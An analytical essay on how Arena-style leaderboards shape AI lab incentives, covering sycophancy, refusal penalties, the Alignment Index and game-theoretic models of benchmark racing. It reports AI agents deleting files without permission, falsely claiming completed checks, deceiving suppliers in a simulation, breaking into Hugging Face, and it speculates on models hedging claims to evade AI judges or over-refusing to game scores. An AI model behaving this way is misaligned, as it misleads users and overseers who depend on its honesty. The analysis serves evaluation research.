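xAI tested for sycophancy using a test published by Anthropic, in which the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In one example, the user asks which element in sodium bicarbonate is missing from a list and says it might be nitrogen, and a sycophantic model agrees. The test measures whether a model gives in to a mistaken claim but not whether it flatters the user, which researchers have studied less.

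The dishonesty test, MASK, puts the model in situations that give it a reason to lie, then separately checks what it believes. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model expresses consistently. With 1,000 questions, a rise from 43% to 49% is probably real, but the faster version's three-point rise could be chance. Sycophancy increased much more, nearly tripling in one version and more than tripling in the other.

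So xAI trained a model to be likeable, released it knowing that it gave in to users' mistakes more often, and advertised its Arena rank. We would expect this if the claim about labs were true, but it doesn't show that xAI accepted the sycophancy in order to win the rank. In the two weeks before the launch, xAI had shown early versions to its own users, who preferred them to the old model in 65% of blind comparisons. For a company with a consumer chatbot, that preference was enough reason to release the new model, regardless of its Arena rank.

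xAI also reports having trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and more honest, and says that both efforts worked. They evidently didn't bring the rates back down to Grok 4's level, but a lab indifferent to the problem would hardly have bothered. The launch post also reports fewer factual errors on questions that ask for information, based on a comparison of the faster version with its predecessor, both with web search. A model can apparently become better at looking up facts and worse at contradicting its user in the same round of training.

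xAI continued to work on the problem. In its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) describes using a language model to judge undesirable behaviour such as deception and sycophancy, and reducing the reward for answers that show it. The later SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still has sections on both. The rank itself was short-lived, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with a score of about 1501, according to The Day After AI's *Grok 4.1 Launch*.

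Other evidence about labs' motives is mixed. Chen described researchers who expected that climbing the ranking would make their model less accurate. His account would directly support the claim about labs, but it is secondhand. Meta tuned a version of Maverick to appeal to voters but never released it to the public. OpenAI put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts, but these were ChatGPT users rather than leaderboard voters, and their complaints soon forced OpenAI to reverse the decision.

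### In defence of the voters

Much of voters' apparent preference for pleasing answers may be a preference for helpful ones. Someone who asks for comfort or a birthday poem doesn't need the most accurate answer, and someone who asks for an explanation needs one they can follow. To estimate how much users gain from a system that suits their tastes, Fradkin and colleagues took ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with the range of tastes they had found in Arena's votes. A system that picked the best answer for each user and prompt beat the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time. But the models it picked averaged 63 on a benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

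On this view, when a model with weaker benchmark scores wins in a ranking, the ranking reflects something that benchmarks miss. But the simulation counts whatever users would choose as a benefit, including the choices of people who overlook errors. It can show that users want different things, but not that getting them makes users better off.

Arena also ranks models separately on hard and expert-level prompts. This helps somewhat, because a person who can write an expert question is more likely to spot a wrong answer to it. But Arena selects these battles by their prompts, so the voter may not be an expert.

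The best argument for the votes is that capable models generally do well in them. In Compar:IA, the French arena, Zilinskas and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the ordinary ranking and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appear in both. The correlation was 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 0.42 with LiveBench, which had only 17 models in common with the arena. These correlations should be much lower if voters mostly rewarded charm. Compar:IA's ranking also has a 0.79 correlation with Arena's, so Arena's ranking probably tracks capability in a similar way.

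A correlation across dozens of models of very different ability is weaker evidence about the few at the top, where the labs compete. Almost any sensible measure will rank a 2026 model above one from 2024, but it is harder to rank the more accurate of two leading models first.

### Rank and accuracy in November 2026

Three leading models illustrate how far the measures can diverge. The Arena scores, as reported by IT之家, are for the general text board in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The other column shows scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

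| Model and setting on Arena | Arena score | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1527 ±10 | 59 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 1511 ±6 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1503 ±9 | 65 |

Meta's Muse Wonder ranks above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Arena but scores far lower on Artificial Analysis' index, with 44 to Fable 5.2's 65. Fable 5.2's score is the highest of the 74 models listed in the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Muse Wonder's score comes from the firm's November article on Muse Ember, a cheaper Meta model. This looks like a good example of voters preferring a more engaging model to a more capable one.

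This example is weaker than it looks. The two Arena intervals overlap between 1505 and 1512, so the models are tied, and even an 8-point lead would mean winning only 51% of battles. Fable 5.2's index score, like Fable 5's, also allows for fallback answers, so the two columns may not describe exactly the same service.

The two measures also cover different work. The current index gives a quarter of its weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, and many of its tasks require a model to work as an agent with tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Arena's text board mostly records opinions on short conversations. Arena's voters do rank Fable 5.2 first on the board for building web pages, with 1824 points, and it also leads Arena's agent board. Muse Wonder's strengths also go beyond appealing to voters. It scored 1659 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, against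 1609 for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which rank first and second on Arena, are some evidence against the view that votes reward confident but false answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models give a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an admission of ignorance, when they don't answer a factual question fully correctly. Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Carbon had the second lowest, at 11%.

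The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly (68%), but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. Arena voters prefer Carbon, the model that guesses less. It is 24 points ahead of Fable 5.1, and their intervals do not overlap.

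A year earlier, Google had led Arena with Gemini 3 Pro, a model that often guessed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it was the most accurate model on the first version of the same test but still had a high rate of wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions, so the two models' figures aren't directly comparable. Still, both models reached first place, although one often guessed and the other seldom did, which suggests that how often a model guesses doesn't decide its rank.

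Such pairs prove very little in either direction, because anyone who looks through a long ranking can find examples for both sides. If two measures follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the chance that they put two randomly chosen models in opposite orders is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

With a correlation of 0.7, about 25% of model pairs would be in the wrong order. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, so that would be more than a thousand pairs, even if Arena and the benchmarks agreed as well as they seem to. A better test would compare all the leading models at the same settings and check whether, among models of similar general ability, those that make fewer factual errors rank higher.

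### One vote and weeks of use

An Arena vote records only which of two answers someone preferred at the time. People often call these votes a measure of engagement, but technology companies use that word for how often people return to a product, how long they stay and how much they use it. Arena doesn't measure whether a voter would want to talk to the same model again next week.

The answers that win votes may not be the ones that keep people using a model. Praise that wins a vote may become tiresome by the tenth conversation, and if it does, a lab that trains on votes will lose users. A model can also keep people coming back by making them dependent on it, even if no single answer looks excessive. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The forum post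 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the statement.

Some harms appear only after the conversation, so votes can't record them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic answers make people more convinced that they behaved rightly and less willing to repair a conflict. A person who asks about a quarrel with a sister might sincerely vote for the answer that takes their side, then regret it a month later when the two still aren't speaking.

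Arena can't reward a lab for avoiding this kind of harm, but it contributes little to the strongest incentive to cause it. A lab that wants people to spend more time with its chatbot can track how they use its own app over time and train on that data.

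## How rankings treat refusals and safe behaviour

If a user asks two models to write a phishing email and only one does, the user will usually vote for that one. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the other model's loss the same weight as a loss for a badly written answer. An arena-style ranking can therefore penalise a model for behaving safely, though the size of the penalty depends on how often its rivals answer requests it declines.

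### How people react when a model declines

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Stefan Pasch, 2025), a study of refusals in Arena's data, separates the two main reasons models decline requests. In an ethical refusal, the model could do the task but treats it as wrong or dangerous. In a technical refusal, the model can't do the task, for example because it has no access to today's share prices. Users don't get what they asked for in either case, but an ethical refusal may also seem to criticise them for asking.

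People dislike even technical refusals. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied when the chatbot said it was unable to answer. Among participants who met few refusals, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale, but their average satisfaction with all the answers stayed slightly below that of participants who met no refusals.

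The wording of an ethical refusal matters too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that users generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and an alternative. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the way a chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. A lab can therefore probably win back some votes by making its model's refusals more graceful, without having it answer more harmful requests. But these results did not come from Arena battles, where a voter can see another model's full answer beside the refusal, which presumably makes even a graceful refusal look worse.

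Arena could exclude such battles from the ranking, as it already does for one kind of technical refusal. Since September 2025 it has dropped text battles in which the user asked for an image by mistake, according to its changelog. The changelog describes several other filters, including one for the rare battles between a model and itself, but none for ethical refusals or harmful prompts. Arena's April 2026 policy does not mention them either. Unless Arena removes these battles at some other stage, they count like any others.

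Filtering out every refusal would create a worse problem, because a model could avoid losing on any difficult question by declining to answer it. The filter would also remove battles that models should lose for refusing harmless requests. A fair filter would remove only the battles in which refusing was right, so Arena would have to decide which requests a model should refuse.

### What caution costs in points

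Let q be the share of a model's battles in which it declines and its opponent answers, and let w be the share of those battles that it wins anyway, counting a tie as half a win. If the model is otherwise level with its opponents, its overall win rate is

1/2 − q(1/2 − w).

When two models are almost evenly matched, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points on the Arena scale. The table gives the resulting loss for two assumed values of w.

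| Battles in which only this model declines | Points lost if it wins 10% of them | Points lost if it wins 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 3% | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 14 | 7 |
| 10% | 28 | 14 |

At 1% or less, the loss is smaller than the margin of error on almost any model's score, but it could still change the order at the top. In IT之家's ranking for the first week of September 2026, three points separated first place from third, so an extra 1% of lone refusals could have moved Claude Fable 5 out of first place. However, the margins of error were about ±5, so the three models were statistically tied.

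Clearly harmful requests account for very little of this. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, or about 0.4%, for a safety test published in December 2026. The true share could be higher, because Arena was choosing test cases, not counting every harmful request. The 15 models it tested carried out such requests about 15% of the time. At those rates, a model that always refused would be the only one refusing in just 0.06% of its battles, and would lose about 0.2 points as a result. Even if harmful requests were ten times as common, it would lose about 2 points.

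A cautious model can lose many more votes by refusing borderline requests than by refusing to help with obvious crimes, because its rivals answer most of the borderline ones. These might include a nurse's question about lethal doses, a programmer's question about how an attack works, or a novelist's request for a convincing villain. Voting therefore puts far more pressure on labs to stop refusing borderline requests than to start helping with obvious crimes.

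Refusals can also lower a model's score more on a board for one subject. Since November 2025, Arena has ranked models separately in eight occupational fields, including medicine and the life sciences. If a model refused when its opponent didn't in a fifth of its battles in one field, and won 10% of those battles, it would lose about 56 points on that board, though its overall score might barely change.

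Style control reduces the penalty for refusals, though Arena didn't design it for this. Refusals tend to be short, so the regression attributes part of their poor results to length. Arena's 2024 length coefficient and the spread of lengths in Fradkin and colleagues' data imply that a refusal a tenth as long as the opposing answer should win only about 40% of the time on length alone. If such a refusal actually wins 10% of the time, it falls 30 percentage points below that rate, compared with 40 points below an even 50%, so style control removes about a quarter of the penalty.

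A model with strict safeguards can still rank first. Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard in early September even though Anthropic screened its prompts. If Arena used the fallback to an older Claude model, that may have helped, because voters would have seen an answer instead of a refusal.

Losing a few points on the leaderboard may matter less than what a reward model learns from the same votes. A refusal that wins 10% of its battles is 382 points behind the answer it faces on those prompts. The Arena score averages this gap over thousands of unrelated battles, but a reward model scores one answer at a time. It can learn that refusing is almost always bad and apply that to requests a model should refuse. Labs can counter this with examples in which the refusal is the better answer. Nvidia, for instance, included synthetic safety examples when it trained a reward model partly on Arena's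 votes.

### Why labs make their models refuse less

Findeis and colleagues found that Meta's experimental Maverick gave slightly fewer avoidant answers than the released version, which is a small piece of evidence that tuning for votes affects refusals. But an avoidant answer isn't always a refusal, and we can't tell from this difference whether the tuned version was more willing to help with anything dangerous.

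A lab has good reasons to reduce needless refusals even if it ignores Arena. Customers complain about them, and a company that pays for a model to answer medical questions is unlikely to keep one that won't discuss doses. OpenAI's researchers also had a safety reason. Their paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model on whether its answer is safe instead of on whether it should refuse the request. A model trained this way can give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. Arena voters would probably prefer that to a flat refusal, so the training could raise a lab's rank even if nobody at the lab had thought about rank.

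Complaints can also change how a model declines requests without making it decline less often. After protests over Fable 5's hidden limits, for example, Anthropic kept flagging prompts but did so openly. Separate classifiers do the flagging, so training the chatbot to please voters would not remove this safeguard.

The evidence that rank affects refusals is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it affects length and tone, where Meta's two versions differed in nearly every answer. Comparing the private variants would be a better test. If a lab repeatedly released the variant with the highest Arena score, and that variant refused less than others that did equally well in the lab's own tests, rank would be the likely reason the released model refused less.

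### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena now also ranks models on some kinds of safe behaviour. Its Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which models worked as agents on people's real tasks, using tools and files. The index scores models on signs of failure in the sessions rather than on which of two answers a voter preferred. These signs include acting without authorisation, false attribution (presumably crediting a statement or decision to the wrong source) and deceptively claiming to have finished. Arena reports that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

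Arena names OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. Of these, only Opus 5.5 ranked in the text board's top ten in late November, in fifth place. Grok 4.7 had been on that board since September but ranked lower, and Arena's changelog up to late October has no text entry for GPT-6.1 Sol. The text board's leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was apparently too new for the October index, so its absence from Arena's list is not evidence about its behaviour.

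The Alignment Index's order also differs from the order for skill at agent work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on about a million sessions by 22 November, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6.1 Sol 13th, while Grok 4.7 is not in the top 15. The difference matters because a safety ranking that largely tracked general capability would give labs no new reason to work on safety, and many safety benchmarks do largely track it, according to research cited in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol's positions suggest that the Alignment Index measures something besides skill, though three models are a small sample.

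#### How precise the scores can be

The index had an average of about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model deletes files without permission in 1% of its sessions, that gives about 33 cases, with a standard error of nearly 6. A rival with a true rate of 1.3% would often appear safer. For a failure that happens once in a thousand sessions, Arena would have only about three cases per model, and such rare failures may be the most serious.

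Failures are also hard to find, since nobody can read 90,000 sessions by hand. In October, Arena replaced simple rules with an AI judge for another agent signal, which measures how reliably a model uses the command line, because the rules had flagged correct tests as failures and missed some errors. If the Alignment Index also relies on an AI judge, the choice of judge could affect how models rank. Arena reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

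#### Whether labs could game it

Some training for the index would be welcome, because a model that asks before deleting files and reports honestly which tests it ran benefits users wherever they use it. The sessions come from people's own work, so a model can't memorise the tasks in advance.

But a lab could also improve its score by making its model overly cautious. An agent that asks permission before every step will rarely exceed its authority, and one that attempts less has fewer chances to make false claims about its work. Arena's other agent rankings should limit this, because they count completed tasks and users' complaints. A lab that wanted only a good headline about alignment might still accept a lower place in those rankings.

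More worryingly, a model could learn to avoid detection. It could replace "I ran the tests" with "the tests should pass", which misleads a hurried user almost as well but is harder for a judge to call a lie. Private testing could also make a model's failure rate look lower by chance. If labs can test variants in agent sessions as they do in battles, a lab that tests ten identical copies of a model that fails in 1% of sessions could expect the best copy to show a failure rate of about 0.7%.

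Arena has had to repair two agent signals that gave models credit for the wrong thing. Until 30 September, its steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that was right the first time earned nothing. The command-line score also ignored sessions in which nothing had gone wrong. Arena explained both changes in its changelog, but a lab that had trained for the old scores would have aimed at the wrong behaviour.

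#### What ordinary sessions leave out

A good score in everyday work might still be a useful sign of how a model behaves elsewhere. *Pressure Reveals Character* tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found a general factor behind many kinds of aligned behaviour, similar to the one found in human intelligence tests, so models that were honest in one kind of situation tended to behave well in others.

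But the exceptions can be serious. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* described a simulation in which each model got $500, a vending machine and a year to make as much money as it could. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are among the best models on Arena's index, and GPT-6 Sol is an earlier relative of GPT-6.1 Sol.

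The two results are compatible because the failures Arena describes mostly harm the user who assigned the task, while the simulated suppliers were outsiders. The models were also told to make as much money as possible, which gave them a reason to cheat that few ordinary sessions would. A lab could therefore do well on the index with an agent that is honest only with its user.

#### Whether the index has changed what labs do

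Arena reports that alignment has improved from one generation of models to the next. The index can't have caused this, since labs had trained all 27 models before it appeared. OpenAI's motive was an incident in which its agents went beyond their task and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It then built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra first appeared on an Arena board on 5 September, a month before the index.

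OpenAI wrote this test itself, so the 0% is weaker evidence than an outsider's result would be. Still, a public failure evidently gave the company a reason to improve this behaviour before any ranking did. OpenAI also advertised Astra as its most aligned model, which suggests labs see some publicity value in safety. A high place on the Alignment Index could therefore become worth competing for, but it is too early to tell from models released since October.

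### A ranking that rewards refusals

Arena treated refusal as the right response in its December 2026 safety test. It gave 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet connection. It ran every request five times on each model and used other AI models to judge whether the model had actually helped. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

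On average, a model complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests. This figure comes from repeated attempts in which nobody pressed the models to reconsider, although 凤凰网科技 presents it as persistence wearing down a model's defences. If every attempt had carried the same independent 15% risk of compliance, about 56% of requests would have succeeded at least once. The actual figure is much lower, which means that models tended to comply with the same requests repeatedly. This should make the weak spots easier for a lab to find and fix.

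The test also revealed failures that would not show up in a chat battle. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing, so a voter who read only the final message would have seen a proper refusal.

A model that refused everything would come first in this ranking, so it is easy to game in the opposite direction from the text board. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index designed to avoid this. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Arena could do the same by adding harmless requests from its own conversations. Arena plans to test closed models next, which would bring in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the labs for which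 a high rank on the text board matters most.

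## Why competition for rank diverts effort, and which rules could change that

A lab that gains much more from ranking first than second has a reason to put effort into raising its score by a few points, even if no user would notice the difference. Its rivals have the same reason, and each lab can cancel the others' gains by raising its own score. Several papers from 2026 use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out where this competition leads and which rules would help.

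### A race without a resting point

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe a game between a tester and a group of labs. Each lab's model has a hidden quality, which the labs know and the tester doesn't. A lab can lift its score above what that quality would earn by spending effort on the benchmark itself, a practice known as benchmaxxing. Its payoff is

reward for its rank − cost of the extra effort.

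Chen and colleagues ask whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing only its own. A hypothetical example with two labs shows why it may not. Suppose lab A's model would score 1510 without special effort and lab B's would score 1500. Each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $30 million more than second.

| Situation | A spends ($m) | B spends ($m) | A's score | B's score | Who would change |
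|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab spends | 0 | 0 | 1510 | 1500 | B, to overtake |
| B overtakes | 0 | 11 | 1510 | 1511 | A, to retake the lead |
| A answers | 2 | 11 | 1512 | 1511 | B, to overtake again |
| B reaches its limit | 20 | 29 | 1530 | 1529 | B, to stop spending |
| B gives up | 20 | 0 | 1530 | 1500 | A, to stop spending |

In the fourth row, B would have to spend $31 million to get ahead, which is more than the prize is worth, so B does better to spend nothing. But then A is wasting its $20 million, because it would rank first without spending it. Once A stops spending, the labs are back in the first row.

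Chen and colleagues prove the general result for any number of labs, assuming that effort brings diminishing returns and that better models keep their advantage as scores rise. If the labs settle on definite amounts of effort, those amounts must all be zero. This happens only if passing the model directly above would cost every lab at least as much as the higher place is worth. With a prize of $8 million, for instance, B would have no reason to overtake, and the ranking would show the true order. The theorem implies that a race starts only when the gap in reward between neighbouring places is large, which contradicts a remark in the paper that attributes the race to "sufficiently flat" rewards.

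The proof leaves open the possibility that labs vary their spending unpredictably. The example has a stable pattern of this kind, in which neither lab can do better by changing how it chooses its spending. A spends nothing a third of the time and otherwise picks a random amount between 0 and $20 million. B also spends nothing a third of the time and otherwise picks a random amount between $10 million and $30 million. Together they spend an average of $20 million competing for a $30 million prize, which wastes two-thirds of its value, and B, the lab with the worse model, still comes first 44% of the time.

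Whether Arena meets the condition for a race depends on what overtaking costs and what a place is worth. Overtaking is probably cheap at the top, since 7 points separated the first two models in November 2026 and Mark Zuckerberg said his team had fairly easily tuned a model to rank well. Nobody has published the value of first place. Noise in the votes should weaken the incentive a little, because an extra point only improves a lab's chance of leading. Given the top two models' margins of error, a point would raise that chance by about 7 percentage points for a lab tied with its rival. In the example, that increase is still worth $2.1 million, about twice what the point costs.

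The theoretical model treats the quality of each lab's AI model as fixed, so effort spent on the benchmark costs money but never takes researchers or computing time away from improving the AI model. Such diversion is likely, since both are limited at every lab, but the theorem doesn't prove that it happens. The theoretical model also assumes that the extra effort has no value to users, but on Arena, some of what a lab does to win votes, such as explaining things more clearly, makes its AI model better.

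### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the tester gives every model the same extra training on the kind of task in the benchmark before scoring it. A lab that has already trained for the test then has little advantage, because the extra training gives its rivals the same easy gains, and further gains take a lot of effort.

To estimate how much extra training would change a ranking, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for hidden quality and fitted a curve to each model's accuracy during training. Without any tuning by the tester, 18 additional training steps of eight examples each would change the order of two models. After the tester had given every model 3,000 steps, a lab would need at least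 384,668 more, or about 3.1 million examples.

The shape of the curves explains much of the difference. Accuracy, on a suitably stretched scale, rises with the logarithm of one plus the number of steps. Eighteen steps multiply the number inside the logarithm by 19 for an untuned model, but by only 1.006 for a model that has already had 3,000 steps. The tuned model would need about 54,000 more steps to multiply it by 19. The rest of the difference presumably arises because the larger models also gained more from the tuning, which widened the gaps between neighbours.

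The figure of 384,668 is a rough extrapolation from curves fitted to one family of models on one benchmark, although the paper reports similar curves for eight others. Much less tuning might be enough. For the pair of models that was hardest to keep in order, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps would deter a lab that valued the higher place at 1,000 steps of effort.

Arena would struggle to use this method. It can't retrain the closed models at the top of its ranking, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't share the weights. A lab could offer to do the tuning itself, but it would then control the step meant to stop it from gaining an advantage. Arena also has no fixed task to tune for. The nearest equivalent would be to train every model on past conversations and votes, which would teach them all to write the long, cheerful answers that voters like. The scores would also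 belong to tuned copies that nobody can use, as happened with Llama 4.

Arena has two partial substitutes for tune-before-test. Style control removes most of the reward for longer and more heavily formatted answers. Arena could also give all labs the same recent prompts and votes. In Singh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the first batch of arena data brought most of the gain, so a lab with extra data would have less of an advantage if every lab had a reasonable amount. The drawback of sharing data is that labs would train the models they release on it, whereas in tune-before-test the tester tunes copies and discards them after the test.

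### Whether competition makes models alike

A single hidden quality can't represent a lab that is good at code and poor at prose, so *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) lets each lab divide its investment among several skills. The labs in this model care about their average win rate, weighted by topic, not their rank.

That difference affects stability. An extra Arena point raises a model's win rate against an equal opponent by about 0.14 percentage points, but it changes the model's rank only if a rival is within a point. When rewards rise smoothly with skill and investment brings sufficiently diminishing returns, the game has an equilibrium. Raman and colleagues also show that the equilibrium can disappear if tiny differences in skill decide who wins. Two labs then have an incentive to leapfrog each other, much as in the game about rank.

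When the labs do settle, those that are equally efficient at building each skill can end up with identical models, an outcome the researchers call monoculture. Labs with different strengths may specialise. In one of the paper's examples, two skills, say coding and writing, count equally, and each lab is four times as efficient at one of them. The coding lab invests only in coding, wins two-thirds of the coding battles and loses two-thirds of the writing battles, while the other lab does the reverse. A little more investment in its own speciality would only break even, but the same investment in the other skill would return just half of what the lab put in, so neither lab has a reason to become more like the other.

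The weights can also lead different labs to develop similar skills. In another example, two labs with very different methods end up with almost the same balance of skills when one skill counts for 65% of the score. On Arena, the weights depend on what visitors ask. If they ask for more code this year than last, every lab that wants a higher overall score has a reason to put more effort into code.

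#### What Arena's records show

Raman and colleagues tested which outcome is closer to reality using Arena's scores for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They compared eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, after adjusting for the labs' overall strength and the categories' difficulty.

The researchers found little sign of monoculture. Labs' profiles were hardly more alike than randomly shuffled profiles, though some groups did resemble each other. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, while OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions. In 29 of 104 combinations of lab and category, the lab was above or below expectation in every quarter. However, the differences between categories shrank later in the period.

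Labs improved most where they were furthest behind. Raman and colleagues examined 106 cases in which one of 12 labs replaced its top-ranked model, and compared the new model's gain in each category with the old model's gap to the best rival. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Labs would produce this pattern if they used the rankings to decide what to fix, but also if they responded to customers' complaints or found it easier to copy a known technique than to invent one. Raman and colleagues say their data can't show that the evaluation caused the convergence.

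The 4.8 may also be too high. A model that was unlucky in its votes looks further behind than it is, so its successor seems to improve more than it did. The researchers' correction for this made almost no difference. But their regression also compares each lab's results in a category with the lab's own average over about nine releases. With so few releases, ordinary variation looks partly like catching up, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

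The field has become much more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% and its advantage over the fiftieth by 66%. This is good for users, who have more strong models to choose from, but it makes the race worse in the game about rank, because overtaking takes less effort while first place may be worth as much as before.

Customers' behaviour takes some of the pressure off labs to rank first. On OpenRouter, the service through which companies switch between models, the number of labs in use, adjusted for the size of their shares, rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 Arena points of the leader received 70% of the traffic. If buyers are content to choose anywhere within such a wide band, first place should be worth less to a lab than its marketing department may think, at least with this kind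 of customer.

### Voters who want different things

The way a ranking combines votes can affect how similar labs' models become. *Impacts of aggregation on model diversity and consumer utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026), cited by Raman and colleagues, found that an ordinary win rate can encourage labs to make similar models, while differently weighted win rates can encourage them to specialise.

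Competition for rank may divert effort partly because of how the Bradley-Terry formula relates strength to wins. A small gain in strength raises a model's chance of winning in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its current chance. That product is 0.25 when the model wins half its battles on a topic and 0.09 when it wins 90%, so the same improvement adds almost three times as much to the win rate where the model is average as where it already excels. A lab that wants its model to be outstanding for lawyers therefore gets little credit on the leaderboard for the last and perhaps most valuable part of the work.

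*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) points to a more basic problem, that very different groups of voters can produce the same totals. Suppose 60% of voters rank six models, a to f, in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley-Terry ranking runs from a to f, so its top three are the minority's three least favourite models. The paper also constructs another population with exactly the same totals in every pairing, in which everybody's favourite is among the top three. Pooled votes can't distinguish these populations, however many votes are collected.

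They propose a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models passes if there is no model outside it that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the top three fail. A ranking is locally stable if its top-k list passes for every k.

To test Arena's method, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters based on 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of prompt in Arena's public data. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed for the top four and the top five when voters interested in the same category had very similar tastes, but passed everywhere when their tastes varied a great deal. The researchers' own two methods passed in every case. These results show that the problem can arise with realistic rankings, but the researchers assumed that people fall into groups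 by the type of prompt, while real visitors may use several types.

The new methods would also require more comparisons from each voter. That number grows with the length of the list, and the site has to choose each pair based on the person's earlier votes. In the public log from 2023 and 2024, Arena had fewer than four battles per voter identifier, so it would need a panel of regular voters, who would probably be even less typical of the public than its current voters.

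A simpler way to represent a minority is to give it its own board, as Arena does for several subjects and occupations. In their analysis of copied models, Hays and colleagues treat each board as the set of models that one kind of customer would consider. On that view, a lab that can't win the overall ranking can still have a good reason to enter and specialise if it can win another board. But each new board also gives labs another first place to advertise, and small boards have fewer votes, so luck affects their rankings more.

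### Arena's position as a company

LMArena, which would have to adopt any of these rules, is a fast-growing business. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly triple its valuation in May 2025. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

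The public site is free, and Arena earns its money from a service called AI Evaluations. It launched the service in September 2025 to sell labs and other businesses detailed analyses based on its visitors' feedback, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was $30 million in January 2026. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had reached $100 million by June.

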